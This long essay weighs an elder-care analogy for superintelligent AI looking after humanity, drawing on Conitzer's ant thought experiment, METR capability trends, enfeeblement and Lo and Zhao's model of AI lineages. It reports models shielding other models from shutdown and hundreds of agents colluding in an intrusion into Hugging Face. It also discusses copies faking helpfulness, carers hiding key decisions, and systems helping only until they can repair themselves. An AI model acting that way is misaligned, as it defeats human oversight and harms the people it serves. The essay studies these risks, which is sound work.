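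Slight kindness may be enough for an AI to leave Earth to humanity, but only if the AI values a living, continuing humanity more than a substitute that uses fewer resources, and by more than it values the resources saved. If it mainly wants to remember people, an archive will satisfy it. If it wants the people now alive to be happy, letting them live out their lives in comfort as the last generation is enough, and Earth's sunlight is available for other uses in little more than a century.

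An AI could stop caring for humanity even if the care took few of its resources. If the risk of that were 1 percent each year, humanity would have almost no chance of being cared for for a thousand years. The light burden does remove one common reason for stopping, since exhaustion and lost income drive many human carers to give up. An AI would be more likely to stop because its values had drifted or because it preferred to use the planet for something else.

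### What people born later can claim

If AI owes humanity care because humanity made it, the obligation would seem to be to its makers, who include the engineers who trained it and perhaps the millions of people whose writing it learned from. Someone born in 2400 will have done neither. An AI that had looked after its makers until the last of them died might reasonably conclude that it had fulfilled its obligation.

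Families offer little guidance on how an AI should treat people born after the generation that built it. People feel responsible for their parents, less so for their parents' other relatives, and hardly anyone feels bound to support a great-great-grandniece. If the generation that built AI is its parent, people born later are more like its much younger siblings, or those siblings' descendants. A grown son may well raise a small sister after their parents die, but he is then looking after a child, and he doesn't expect to do the same for her grandchildren.

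Perhaps the debt passes to the makers' heirs, as the right to collect a loan does. Parents also care what happens to their children and grandchildren, so an AI that wanted to repay its makers properly would have to look after their descendants too. This argument is most convincing for the next generation or two, whom the makers know and love, and less so for people who live ten thousand years later. A debt of any fixed size will also eventually be settled.

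*The Endless Umbilical Cord*, a paper on what parents owe their grown children, suggests a different basis. It argues that creating children exposes them to life's risks, that someone who exposes others to risk often has to limit the damage and compensate for it, and that parents therefore have lifelong obligations to their children. Applied to AI, this argument first gives humans obligations to the systems they make, which is a problem for anyone who wants to argue that those systems owe humans something.

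But the principle could later support humanity's claim to care. If AI systems come to run the farms, hospitals and power grids, they will shape the risks that every newborn faces. They may also have let older skills disappear, leaving people unable to manage without AI. A girl born into that world could claim care from the AI because it had helped make her dependent, regardless of who built it. That claim would not weaken from one generation to the next.

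This argument covers people only once they exist. Someone who is never born isn't exposed to any risk and has no claim to compensation, so on this account the comfortable last generation wrongs no future person. The objection has to come from living people who want children or who have spent their lives on work they expected others to continue. A scientist who plants a forest for a two-hundred-year experiment loses something if nobody will be there to read the results, even if the AI keeps her comfortable.

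A claim also has no effect unless the AI is disposed to honor it, and how developers describe the dependents during training could matter a good deal. Balogh's small learner had no trouble with people it had never met because it responded to anyone in the role of a thirsty person. Such a disposition would apply to a girl born in 2400 without adjustment. If the disposition instead depended on the close personal histories that Hendrycks recommends, the AI would have to form new bonds with each generation, because everyone who shared those histories would be dead within about a century.

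## A much larger gap in ability: Conitzer's humans aligned to ants

An AI system could have a lasting disposition to look after people, including those born centuries from now, and still serve them badly because it understood so much more than they did. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2025) explores this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by supposing that ants had aligned humans with the ants' interests.

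In Conitzer's thought experiment, the humans stand for superintelligent AI and the ants stand for humanity. The humans do what the ants want, as the ants understand it, which may differ from what a human would consider good for ants. Conitzer assumes that such alignment is feasible. He also rules out improving the ants' minds, because he assumes people will not merge with machines.

### Seven ways to serve an ant colony

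Conitzer tells the story through seven short memoirs by humans who serve the ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, paying more attention to the kill than to their own safety. They have never studied anything else, so when a disease spreads they have no idea what to do, and colonies collapse.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom and something like a reward for killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and drop the animals right next to the colonies for the pleasure of spearing them. Some ants get eaten. Conitzer stresses that the ants couldn't have foreseen this and can't understand it afterward, because they have no concept of a farm.

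Tighter rules prevent the farms but harm the ants in other ways. In one memoir, the humans may study whatever they like in their spare time but must keep to their old tasks, so they identify the fungus that is killing the ants and go on learning while the colonies die. In another, they may only give advice. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection. Other humans may act on what they know as long as the ants can recognize the action. They steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse.

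In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything that leaves the Ant Hill and the rest of the ants' surroundings unchanged. They guard against new diseases, start work on meteorites and volcanoes, and spread through the galaxy for the ants' safety. But the ants can never leave Earth, because a colony in space would need a different kind of ant hill.

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides, after some controversy, that some ants should travel at nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the options would have to be quite different from real ants. If the Council gave up and instead maximized the ants' pleasure minus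 their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

Conitzer concludes that none of these arrangements is completely satisfactory, and that many current approaches to alignment would fall short for an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He doesn't conclude that the approaches are worthless or the problem hopeless. He suspects that many researchers have a more modest AI in mind, such as one that is faster or better at engineering than people but understands the world less well in some ways. He grants that people might settle for some of the outcomes in the memoirs, and that he may have missed a better one.

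Conitzer thinks true superintelligence would require researchers to face some of the hardest questions in philosophy, including whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, an AI might discover them without human guidance, but people might not like what it found. In his example, the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard.

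### What the case of a frail parent leaves out

A frail mother could once judge the decisions her son now makes for her. She may have told him at sixty that she never wanted to live in a nursing home, and even if she didn't, he can infer what she would have wanted from decades of her choices. The Council can't infer what ants would want from space travel in this way, because no ant has ever had an opinion on it. Humanity would be in the ants' position whenever an AI saw an option that no human had ever conceived of.

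The ants also die without anyone being greedy, exhausted or indifferent. A human who loved the ants might break the rules and use the antifungal, but the ants would then have to trust that human's judgment about everything else. Hinton's proposal involves the same tradeoff, with humans relying on an AI's care and judgment as a baby relies on its mother's.

The comparison with ants may exaggerate how helpless people would be. Conitzer doubts that people could follow everything a superintelligence discovered, even with enough time and help. He notes that after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. But patients agree to MRI scans, which depend on quantum physics, without knowing any physics. They need to know what the scan is for and what it might do to them, which nobody can explain to an ant. People could therefore keep making sensible decisions long after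 they had stopped following an AI's reasoning, provided that it described the consequences honestly and they could picture them.

Ordinary elder care is most like the sixth memoir. A son might keep his mother in her own house, with her own furniture and mealtimes, and deal with the tax office without troubling her. He treats her home much as Conitzer's humans treat the Ant Hill. This suits a woman of eighty-eight who would hate to move. She gives up a few opportunities that she probably wouldn't have taken, but a species that might last millions of years could give up a great deal.

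### How quickly the gap widens

Between parent and child, the gap opens because the parent declines while the child stays about level. Psychologists usually find that people around seventy take roughly one and a half times as long as people around twenty on simple timed tasks, though the ratio varies with the task. This ratio may overstate how much slower they think. In 2022, Mischa von Krause and colleagues analyzed response times from more than a million people and concluded that mental speed hardly falls before sixty. They attributed most of the slowing before that age to greater caution and slower processes outside the decision, such as pressing the key.

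With AI, humanity's abilities stay about level while the carer's improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this improvement by timing skilled people on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and having AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and an agent may finish them much faster than a person would.

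OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who relays a report in The Information on METR's November update. He gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year:

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements at the upper end of this scale, above 16 hours, were unreliable with the tasks it was using. In March, METR (2026) had also estimated that correcting errors in the human times could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, though it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60 percent reduction. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks but still describes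 AI capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents independently completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in messy real-world work. But OpenAI's figure had doubled in seven months, from 23 percent in March.

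AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that progress there on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

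Neither kind of figure measures wisdom or understanding. A woman of seventy-five may press a button more slowly than her son and still be a better judge of whether to sell the house. METR's original tasks have answers that a program can mark, and models did worse when METR added work that requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

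Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence but very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's opinion, but working out what people want is a large part of looking after them. Practical skills may lag too. In January, METR (2026) estimated that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

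For now, AI is far ahead of humans in some kinds of work and level with or behind them in others, whereas the ants in Conitzer's stories are behind humans in everything that matters.

### What depends on a modest gap

A mother whose son is only modestly more capable than she is can judge his care, refuse it and offer him something in return. They are also both human, so he understands many of her needs from his own experience. These advantages would not all disappear in the same way if the gap in ability widened.

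Her ability to judge his care weakens gradually. She may not understand her heart pills, but she can tell whether she still gets breathless on the stairs. If the effects are hidden or far in the future, she must rely on someone who understands them, such as a pharmacist. Humanity would likewise have to rely first on experts, and then on other AI systems or on tests that don't require anyone to understand the work.

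Such a test has already happened in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that describes the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, and the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But programs checked it step by step, and two organizations of proof-checking experts declared their "full confidence" in it (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

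They could be so confident because mathematicians understand the hypothesis, and programs confirmed that the proof established exactly that statement. Nobody can define good care that exactly. A carer could meet every item on a checklist and still be running the equivalent of an anteater farm. People can't judge a decision once they can't picture what it would lead to. They would reach that point for some decisions long before others, so their overall ability to judge the care would shrink gradually.

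The power to refuse could disappear much more suddenly. A man who doesn't want his daughter's help can lock the door and throw away the pills. Humanity can refuse an AI's help as long as people can switch it off and manage without it. Once they can't, a refusal is only a request, unless AI systems obey laws that enforce it. A kind carer may still respect the request, as a good nurse stops when a patient with dementia pushes the washcloth away, but the patient can't make her stop. People also have to know that there is something to refuse, unlike Conitzer's ants, which never objected to the farms.

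What people can offer in return would probably shrink gradually, one kind of work at a time. It needn't fall to zero just because AI is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in the operating room. But human work stops being worth buying once explaining a job to a person costs more than doing it.

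Katja Grace argued in a 2023 essay that ants could do useful work for humans, such as repairing things in places too small for human hands. Humans don't trade with them because nobody can tell ants what to do or make a deal with them. People can talk to AI systems, so they start from a much better position than ants do. People may also have things other than labor to trade. Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, points out that retired people mostly pay for what they need with property and government benefits. These can keep their value long after their owners stop working, as long as others continue to respect the owners' claims.

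An AI carer would lack a human carer's firsthand understanding of human needs, however small the gap in ability. A son knows what it is like to be hungry, embarrassed or stiff in the morning, so he can often guess what his mother needs before she asks. Conitzer describes an AI that surpasses people intellectually in every other way but has no idea what it is like to be human. He compares it to a scientist who knows everything about color but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room.

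This lack need not get worse as AI improves, and it may matter less, because a more capable system can learn more from what people write and do. A fifty-year-old son has never been ninety either, and he manages partly by listening. A difference in motives could be more dangerous. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* addresses the worry that training could leave an AI with strange, inhuman drives. Such an AI could seem a good carer while the gap in ability was modest, then fail abruptly when it gained new options.

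### Consulting a slower mind

If a carer thinks 100 times as fast as the person it looks after, an hour's consultation lasts 100 hours for the carer, or two and a half working weeks. The gap is smaller for today's AI agents, which METR describes as typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Suppose also that the carer comes across one decision worth discussing in each hour of its own time, and that the dependent needs five minutes to consider each one. The dependent can then deal with 12 decisions an hour. A carer that thinks k times as fast as a person brings k decisions an hour, so once k is above 12, the share that they can discuss is

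12 / k

At ten times human speed, the dependent can still consider everything. At 100 times, the dependent can consider only 12 percent, and at 1,000 times, 1.2 percent. Consultation therefore works fully up to a certain speed, then weakens gradually without reaching zero.

A small share of the decisions may be enough if it includes the ones that matter. A daughter asks her father about his operation but not about which soap to buy, and he probably prefers it that way. But only the carer has time to look at every decision, so the carer has to choose which ones to discuss. A carer that wanted its own way could ask about minor decisions and not mention the important ones.

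An AI carer might lose little by waiting for an answer, since it can pause or work on something else. A daughter who waits while her father looks for his glasses loses part of her afternoon. In an emergency, the delay is more of a problem for the people who depend on the AI. If a power grid will fail within seconds, the AI has to act without asking, and people can influence what it does only through rules they gave it beforehand.

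### When greater ability helps

Many parents would be better off with a more capable child. Greater ability can make care easier to provide, and an AI with the resources of the solar system could keep humanity alive using very little of them. A more capable carer may also understand its dependents better. The humans in Conitzer's first memoir failed the ants partly because they knew too little about disease.

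OpenAI has tested its models on everyday tasks, using criteria that users wrote. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that Astra scored 80 percent overall, compared with 49.3 percent for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Astra scored 90.4 percent on making a meal plan for a parent recently diagnosed with diabetes, a task that many loving sons would do worse. But this is the company's own test, and because it relies on criteria written by people, it can detect better care only as long as people can recognize it.

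Ability alone doesn't determine what a carer wants, either. Humans are far more capable than ants, but a few people spend their careers studying ants, others pour boiling water on their nests, and most rarely think about them. Greater ability increases the effect of whatever disposition the carer already has. A son who knows his mother's habits can use that knowledge to make sure she takes her medicine or to find her bank card and steal from her.

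### Enfeeblement

Even a capable carer with good motives can harm its dependents by doing too much for them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called this danger human enfeeblement. As AI systems take over more work, people could gradually lose the knowledge and skill they need to run their own civilization, and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Russell thought preventing this would take a cultural change toward valuing autonomy, agency and ability, as well as a change in technology.

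Enfeeblement would mean that human ability declined instead of staying level. If a daughter brings her mother every meal, the mother may forget how to cook, but the daughter and the neighbors still know how. If AI cooked for everyone, each generation would learn less from the one before, until nobody was left to teach cooking. People would then resemble aging parents more closely than they do now, because the care itself would have made them decline.

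In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2026) thinks Russell's account leaves out what is most at risk, which is people's ability to care about anything. He fears they will lose it if everything is done for them. By care, Rousse means being involved in the world because things matter to you. This is broader than affection and need not be morally good, so drug cartels care about their business in this sense.

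Rousse describes this ability as a set of skills that need practice. People have to be open to concerns they hadn't planned for and put vague unease into words, as the phrase "sexual harassment" helped women do. They have to commit to a person or a project without guarantees, make requests and promises, and hold one another to them. An AI that always recommends the best option, writes people's letters and arranges their meetings takes away chances to practice these skills. Rousse wants designers to build systems that help people do these things themselves.

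Rousse draws on Brian Christian, who worries that AI systems that look after people might spoil them, and on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who argues that a good caregiver supports the other person's ability to act independently instead of aiming for a fixed result. By that standard, a daughter who lets her father spend twenty minutes buttoning his own shirt may be looking after him better than one who does it for him in two minutes.

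Rousse presents no measurements, and people have given up many skills without ceasing to care about things. Few city dwellers could grow their own food, but plenty of other things matter to them. His argument is strongest for an AI that takes over noticing, choosing and promising, because people need those for almost everything else they do.

A carer could hold back to keep people in practice, but holding back does more harm as the gap in ability grows. A father who does up his own buttons might just be late for breakfast. Conitzer's humans could have preserved the ants' independence by leaving them to deal with the fungus themselves, but the ants would have lost their colonies.

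## Many copies instead of one child: Lo and Zhao's model of AI lineages

A mother who can't tell whether her son is looking after her well may have a daughter who can. An AI carer might run as a million copies, but if those copies all fail together, they offer much less protection than a few children would.

### All of them or none of them

Suppose a woman has four children, and each is 70 percent likely to help her regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99 percent. Now suppose her carers are instead a million identical copies of an AI model, and the model is 70 percent likely to be disposed to help. Either all the copies help or none does, so the chance that she gets help is only 70 percent, however many copies there are.

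Real copies fall in between, because each has different instructions and conversations in its context. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the weights contain a fault that stops every copy from helping, and that without the fault, each copy has an 87.5 percent chance of helping, independently of the others. Each copy is then 70 percent reliable overall, like each of the children. Extra copies can make up for individual lapses, but four copies together still provide help only about 80 percent of the time, and so do a million, because they would all share the fault.

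Independence can also be a disadvantage. The woman with four children needs only one good one. If a single bad carer could do irreparable harm, for instance by releasing a deadly virus, all of them would have to be good. With 1,000 independent systems that are each 99.9 percent safe, the chance that none defects is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

With 1,000 identical copies of one such system, the chance that none defects is 99.9 percent. But in the other 0.1 percent of cases all 1,000 defect together, whereas a lone defector among independent systems would face 999 others that might stop it. Independent carers are therefore safer when the danger is neglect, but identical ones are safer when the danger is a single act that nobody could stop or undo.

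### How siblings divide the work

Human siblings aren't fully independent either. The Swedish study *Will your child take care of you in your old age?* looked at 481 parents in need of care, who had about three children on average. Fifteen percent received care from their children alone, 44 percent from children and others, and 40 percent only from others. If three children were each 70 percent likely to help, independently, fewer than 3 percent of parents would get no help from them. But the "others" include partners and paid carers, who may leave the children with little to do, so the gap doesn't prove that siblings copy each other's neglect.

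Siblings often influence one another for the better. According to *Providing informal care in a changing society*, a review of research on unpaid care, they make each other more likely to help, apparently because they agree that sharing the work is better for everybody. The child who lives nearest, has the closest bond with the parent or has the most free time is more likely to provide care. In *Brothers and sisters sharing in the care of a parent with dementia*, a study of fourteen pairs of siblings, sisters often took the lead, and practical matters and skills also affected who did what.

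The result can be unfair. *Changing dynamics of caregiving*, a synthesis of studies of immigrant families in Europe, quotes a woman of Turkish origin in Belgium whose family had always expected her to clean her parents' home. She also thought her brothers would have struggled to look after their mother. Still, everyone in such a family knows who is responsible for the care.

Copies of a model have no such differences to go by. They are all equally near, skilled and free, so if one concludes that another copy will deal with a problem, the rest may conclude the same. A developer can fix this fairly easily by assigning each copy to a particular person or town. It is harder to replace the check that siblings provide on each other. A sister with her own judgment and conscience may catch her brother selling their mother's furniture, but a copy that inspects another copy's work may have the same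 blind spots.

### To whom the copies are loyal

Siblings sometimes cover for each other too, and sharing weights doesn't determine whom a copy will side with. If training has disposed a model to help whoever is using it, a copy working for a mother and a copy working for her son will oppose each other in a dispute over her house. If the model is disposed to look after people in general, its copies will cooperate to do that. They will also cooperate if the model is mainly disposed to preserve its own kind, and people might not notice the difference until the two aims conflict.

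Researchers at two University of California campuses found that models sometimes protect other models from shutdown, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*.

Copies of a model may communicate even when a developer tries to keep them separate. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents running in separate environments were in contact for several days in July 2026. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026). The other 500 or so did not, so the agents didn't act as a single unit, but they clearly weren't independent either. It would have been a mistake to rely on their separation to make a joint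 failure unlikely.

Copies failing together would hurt the people who depend on them. But the risk of such a failure could also give AI lineages something to gain from helping people, if the lineages would need people to restart them.

### Butler's kind machines

The idea that machines will be kind because they need us is older than computers. In 1863 the English author Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand. He thought people were creating their successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because the machines' existence was "as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". They would need people to feed them, repair them and build new machines.

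In most versions of the elder-care analogy, the parents need the child. In Butler's version, the child also needs the parents, so the analogy requires neither attachment nor the prospect of old age.

Butler's example of cattle is less comforting than he made it sound, because people feed the cattle they depend on but also slaughter them. He claimed that eating meat had added more to animals' happiness than it had taken away, and he pointed out that machines couldn't eat people. But needing an animal is only a reason to keep it alive and useful, and a farmer has little reason to keep an old cow that gives no milk.

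Butler also thought that machines would need people only until the machines could reproduce, and that people would want to give them that ability. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) describes how he developed this idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he pointed out that most machines were made by other machines. He argued that people had an economic interest in improving how machines reproduce. His 1863 letter had ended with a call to destroy every machine immediately.

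### A lineage that needs repairs

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turn Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). Lo studies finance, and their central idea is close to insurance.

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI lineages are like children whose mother takes in any who lose their homes, but only if they used to visit her. The visits take time, but they protect the children against disaster. Restoration corresponds to the mother taking a child in.

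Lo and Zhao count AI in fixed amounts of computing power, each enough to run one copy of a standard model. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, a copy either helps people or puts all its resources into making more copies. The model uses these quantities:

- f is the share of a lineage's copies that help people.
- c is the fraction of a copy's resources that helping costs.
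- p is the chance in each cycle of a failure that hits the whole lineage.
- m is the number of copies that a copy which doesn't help leaves in a normal cycle.
- s is how accurately people target restoration. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s.
- h_H is the number of copies that survive for each one people restore.
- h_A is the number that each copy leaves after a failure without any human help.

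The average number of copies that each copy leaves in the next cycle is then

| | Shared failure | Normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Copy helps people | s·h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Copy doesn't help | (1 − s)h_H + h_A | m |

Lineages that grow faster in the long run become more common. Because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, Lo and Zhao measure it by the average logarithm of growth rather than by average growth:

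I(f) = p·log[f·s·h_H + (1 − f)(1 − s)h_H + h_A] + (1 − p)·log[m(1 − c·f)]

The logarithm matters because a lineage that doubles nineteen times and then vanishes has an excellent average but no survivors.

### Why shared failures make helping pay

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a shared failure has a 5 percent chance of occurring in each cycle, helping costs 10 percent of a copy's resources, and m is 2. People restore every helpful copy and no others, and the lineage can't restore itself. The table applies these numbers to twenty cycles with one shared failure among them:

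| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal cycle | Growth in the failure | Copies at the end per starting copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
| 25% | × 1.95 | × 0.25 | about 81,000 |
| 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.5 | about 99,000 |
| 100% | × 1.8 | × 1 | about 71,000 |

A lineage that never helps anyone grows fastest until the failure destroys it. One that always helps survives the failure intact, but helping slows its growth too much in the other nineteen cycles. A lineage does best when half its copies help.

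Helping people benefits a lineage only because its copies fail together. If failures struck a random 5 percent of copies in every cycle, a lineage that never helped would grow by a factor of 1.9 per cycle, and one that always helped by only 1.76. Losing a few copies at a time does so little harm that protecting against it isn't worth the lost growth. A million copies are poor backup for one another because they are so similar, which is also why people's help is valuable to the lineage.

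The copies don't have to feel anything or plan ahead. Lineages that help people simply leave more copies than lineages that don't.

### Accuracy and self-repair

When people offer only restoration, the share of copies that selection favors is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

provided s is more than one half. If the result is below 0 the share is 0, and if it is above 1 the share is 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second subtracts the protection that unhelpful copies get because people restore some of them by mistake. The third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

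Helping disappears if either deduction becomes too large. The next table gives the limits when helping costs 10 percent, for failures as common as in the example and for rarer ones:

| | Failure in 1 of 20 cycles | Failure in 1 of 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of copies that help | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy needed for any help, if the lineage can't restore itself | above 74% | above 86% |
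| Self-restoration that ends all help, if accuracy is perfect | 53% of human restoration | 20% of human restoration |

At 50 percent accuracy, people would restore helpful and unhelpful copies equally often. If failures were rare, even an accuracy of five in six would give lineages no incentive to help. A lineage would also stop helping long before it could repair itself as well as people can.

The right-hand column is worrying because developers work hard to make failures rare, and in this model every improvement in reliability reduces the pressure on AI to be useful to people.

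A lineage can also put resources into its own repair capacity instead of into helping people. Lo and Zhao find that once this gives more protection than helping does, selection eliminates the help entirely rather than just reducing it. Growth in the number of copies can have a similar effect without any new technology. If a fixed number of engineers must restore more and more copies, each copy gets less help from them, and what it can do for itself matters more.

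The model assumes that copies within a lineage choose independently, so half can help while the other half doesn't. Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage whose copies all do the same thing in each cycle. Selection then favors either complete helpfulness or none. With a failure in one of 20 cycles and perfect accuracy, helpfulness ends once self-restoration reaches about 16 percent of human restoration, compared with 53 percent when copies choose independently. Copies that act as one could be more helpful than a mixed lineage while they depend heavily on people, but they would stop helping earlier and all at once.

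### Benefits that competitors share

Butler treated machines as one group and people as another, so his argument overlooks competition among the machines. Suppose one AI lineage runs the hospitals that keep alive the technicians who repair every lineage's servers. All the lineages benefit, but only one pays for the hospitals, so the others outgrow it. In Lo and Zhao's model, lineages stop helping people entirely if people restore them regardless of how they behaved, no matter how much AI depends on people. A sister who does all the caring for her parents but inherits the same share as her brothers is in much the same position as the lineage that runs the hospitals.

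People could also reward helpful copies in normal times with money, data or hardware. If the reward is a fraction B of what a copy normally earns, selection favors complete helpfulness when

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

which has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. If helping costs 10 percent and people are 75 percent accurate, the reward must be at least 20 percent. This doesn't depend on failures at all, and it resembles what customers do now when they pay for the models that serve them best. It may be the more promising mechanism for as long as people have enough to offer.

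Either way, somebody has to find out which lineages have been helpful. Lo and Zhao imagine two kinds of people, those who check and those who restore whatever has broken down. Checking takes effort, but everyone may benefit if it makes AI more helpful. If everyone benefits equally, the people who check have fewer descendants than those who don't, so checking dies out, and the AI's help does too. If the people who check get some extra benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people check at the start or AI's influence on human growth rises quickly enough.

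This is hard to take literally, because people can change a rule much faster than they can outbreed their neighbors. But the same problem could arise between companies. A company that examined a failed system's record before restarting it would lose customers to a competitor that restarted it immediately.

### Some help, but too little

Selection may favor a helpful share that is greater than zero but still too small to sustain humanity. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful copies raise the human growth rate and unhelpful ones lower it, with more effect as AI becomes more abundant. If that effect has no upper limit, the share that must help for humans to keep growing is

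f_req = β₋ / (β₊ + β₋)

where β₊ measures the benefit from helpful activity and β₋ the harm from the rest. If an unhelpful copy does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, at least a third of copies must help. With a failure in one of 50 cycles, selection favors 20 percent at most. People would be like a mother whose son cooks for her one day a week and takes money from her purse on the others.

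When the share is too small and AI can outgrow humanity without people restoring it, the human population in the model falls toward zero. If AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population can repair less, so the next shared failure cuts the AI population sharply and people recover. AI's dependence on people then protects humanity from elimination, even if the machines are mostly harmful. This is a weaker version of Butler's claim, since it implies that people will survive but not that the machines will treat them kindly.

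Between these cases, chance can determine the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions but random failures. In 52 percent, the helpful share rose high enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. In one of those runs, five early failures held AI back long enough for the human population to grow, which increased its capacity to restore AI. In a run with only one early failure, humanity declined.

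Instead of leaving the outcome to selection, developers can refuse to deploy or copy systems that don't help. But Lo and Zhao show that harsh penalties can backfire when evaluators make mistakes. In their example, evaluators misjudge one copy in ten, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 percent, and faking helpfulness reduces it by 15 percent. Genuine helpfulness wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a copy's growth. Above that range, mistaken penalties slow helpful copies so much that fakers grow faster.

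### How much weight the model can bear

The preprint is dated 18 November 2026. Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model, derive some results and prepare drafts, and they take responsibility for the content.

Lo and Zhao describe the thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody knows the right numbers. Nobody has recorded, for example, how often a failure destroys every copy that people don't restore. To see how hard the conditions are to meet, they tried 400,000 combinations of values in which AI couldn't restore itself and people offered no rewards. The favored share was high enough for human survival in 2.4 percent of them. Under much more favorable ranges, that rose to 99.7 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges they chose, so they are not the odds of human survival.

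The slow pace of selection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the model soon. In simulations of the period after human control ends, with 50 AI cycles per human generation, lineages typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach the share that selection favors. Today a few companies decide which models to train, copy and replace, and their decisions could matter more than selection for centuries. The delay also means AI could keep helping people for generations after the conditions that supported this help had gone, and then gradually stop.

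The model also leaves out foresight. A system that understood its situation could help people for as long as it needed them for repairs, while building the capacity to repair itself. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection in this way.

### When institutions stop needing people

AI lineages may serve people because the lineages depend on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about economies, states and cultures. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the systems also serve people because they can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, most production is by people and for people. Labor has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy.

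States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need encouraged rulers to educate their subjects and extend political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Even harmful ideologies have had a natural limit, because one that destroyed its followers lost the people who spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after its human followers were gone.

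This can happen without any AI seeking power. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a company that has replaced its workers has an interest in laws that let it continue. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. At worst, they expect people to live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. Butler made the same comparison, but he meant it to reassure his readers.

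Both papers attribute humanity's influence to other parties' need for people and expect it to fade as that need ends. Lo and Zhao add that need alone isn't enough, because a lineage may depend on people and still gain nothing by helping them. Their model also produces a form of gradual disempowerment. People can give up some growth to keep the ability to live without AI, which protects them when AI fails. If independence reduces growth by 30 percent and AI fails in one human generation out of ten, selection favors keeping a third of people independent. If AI fails in one generation out of a hundred, the share falls to about 3 percent, too few to exert much control over AI.

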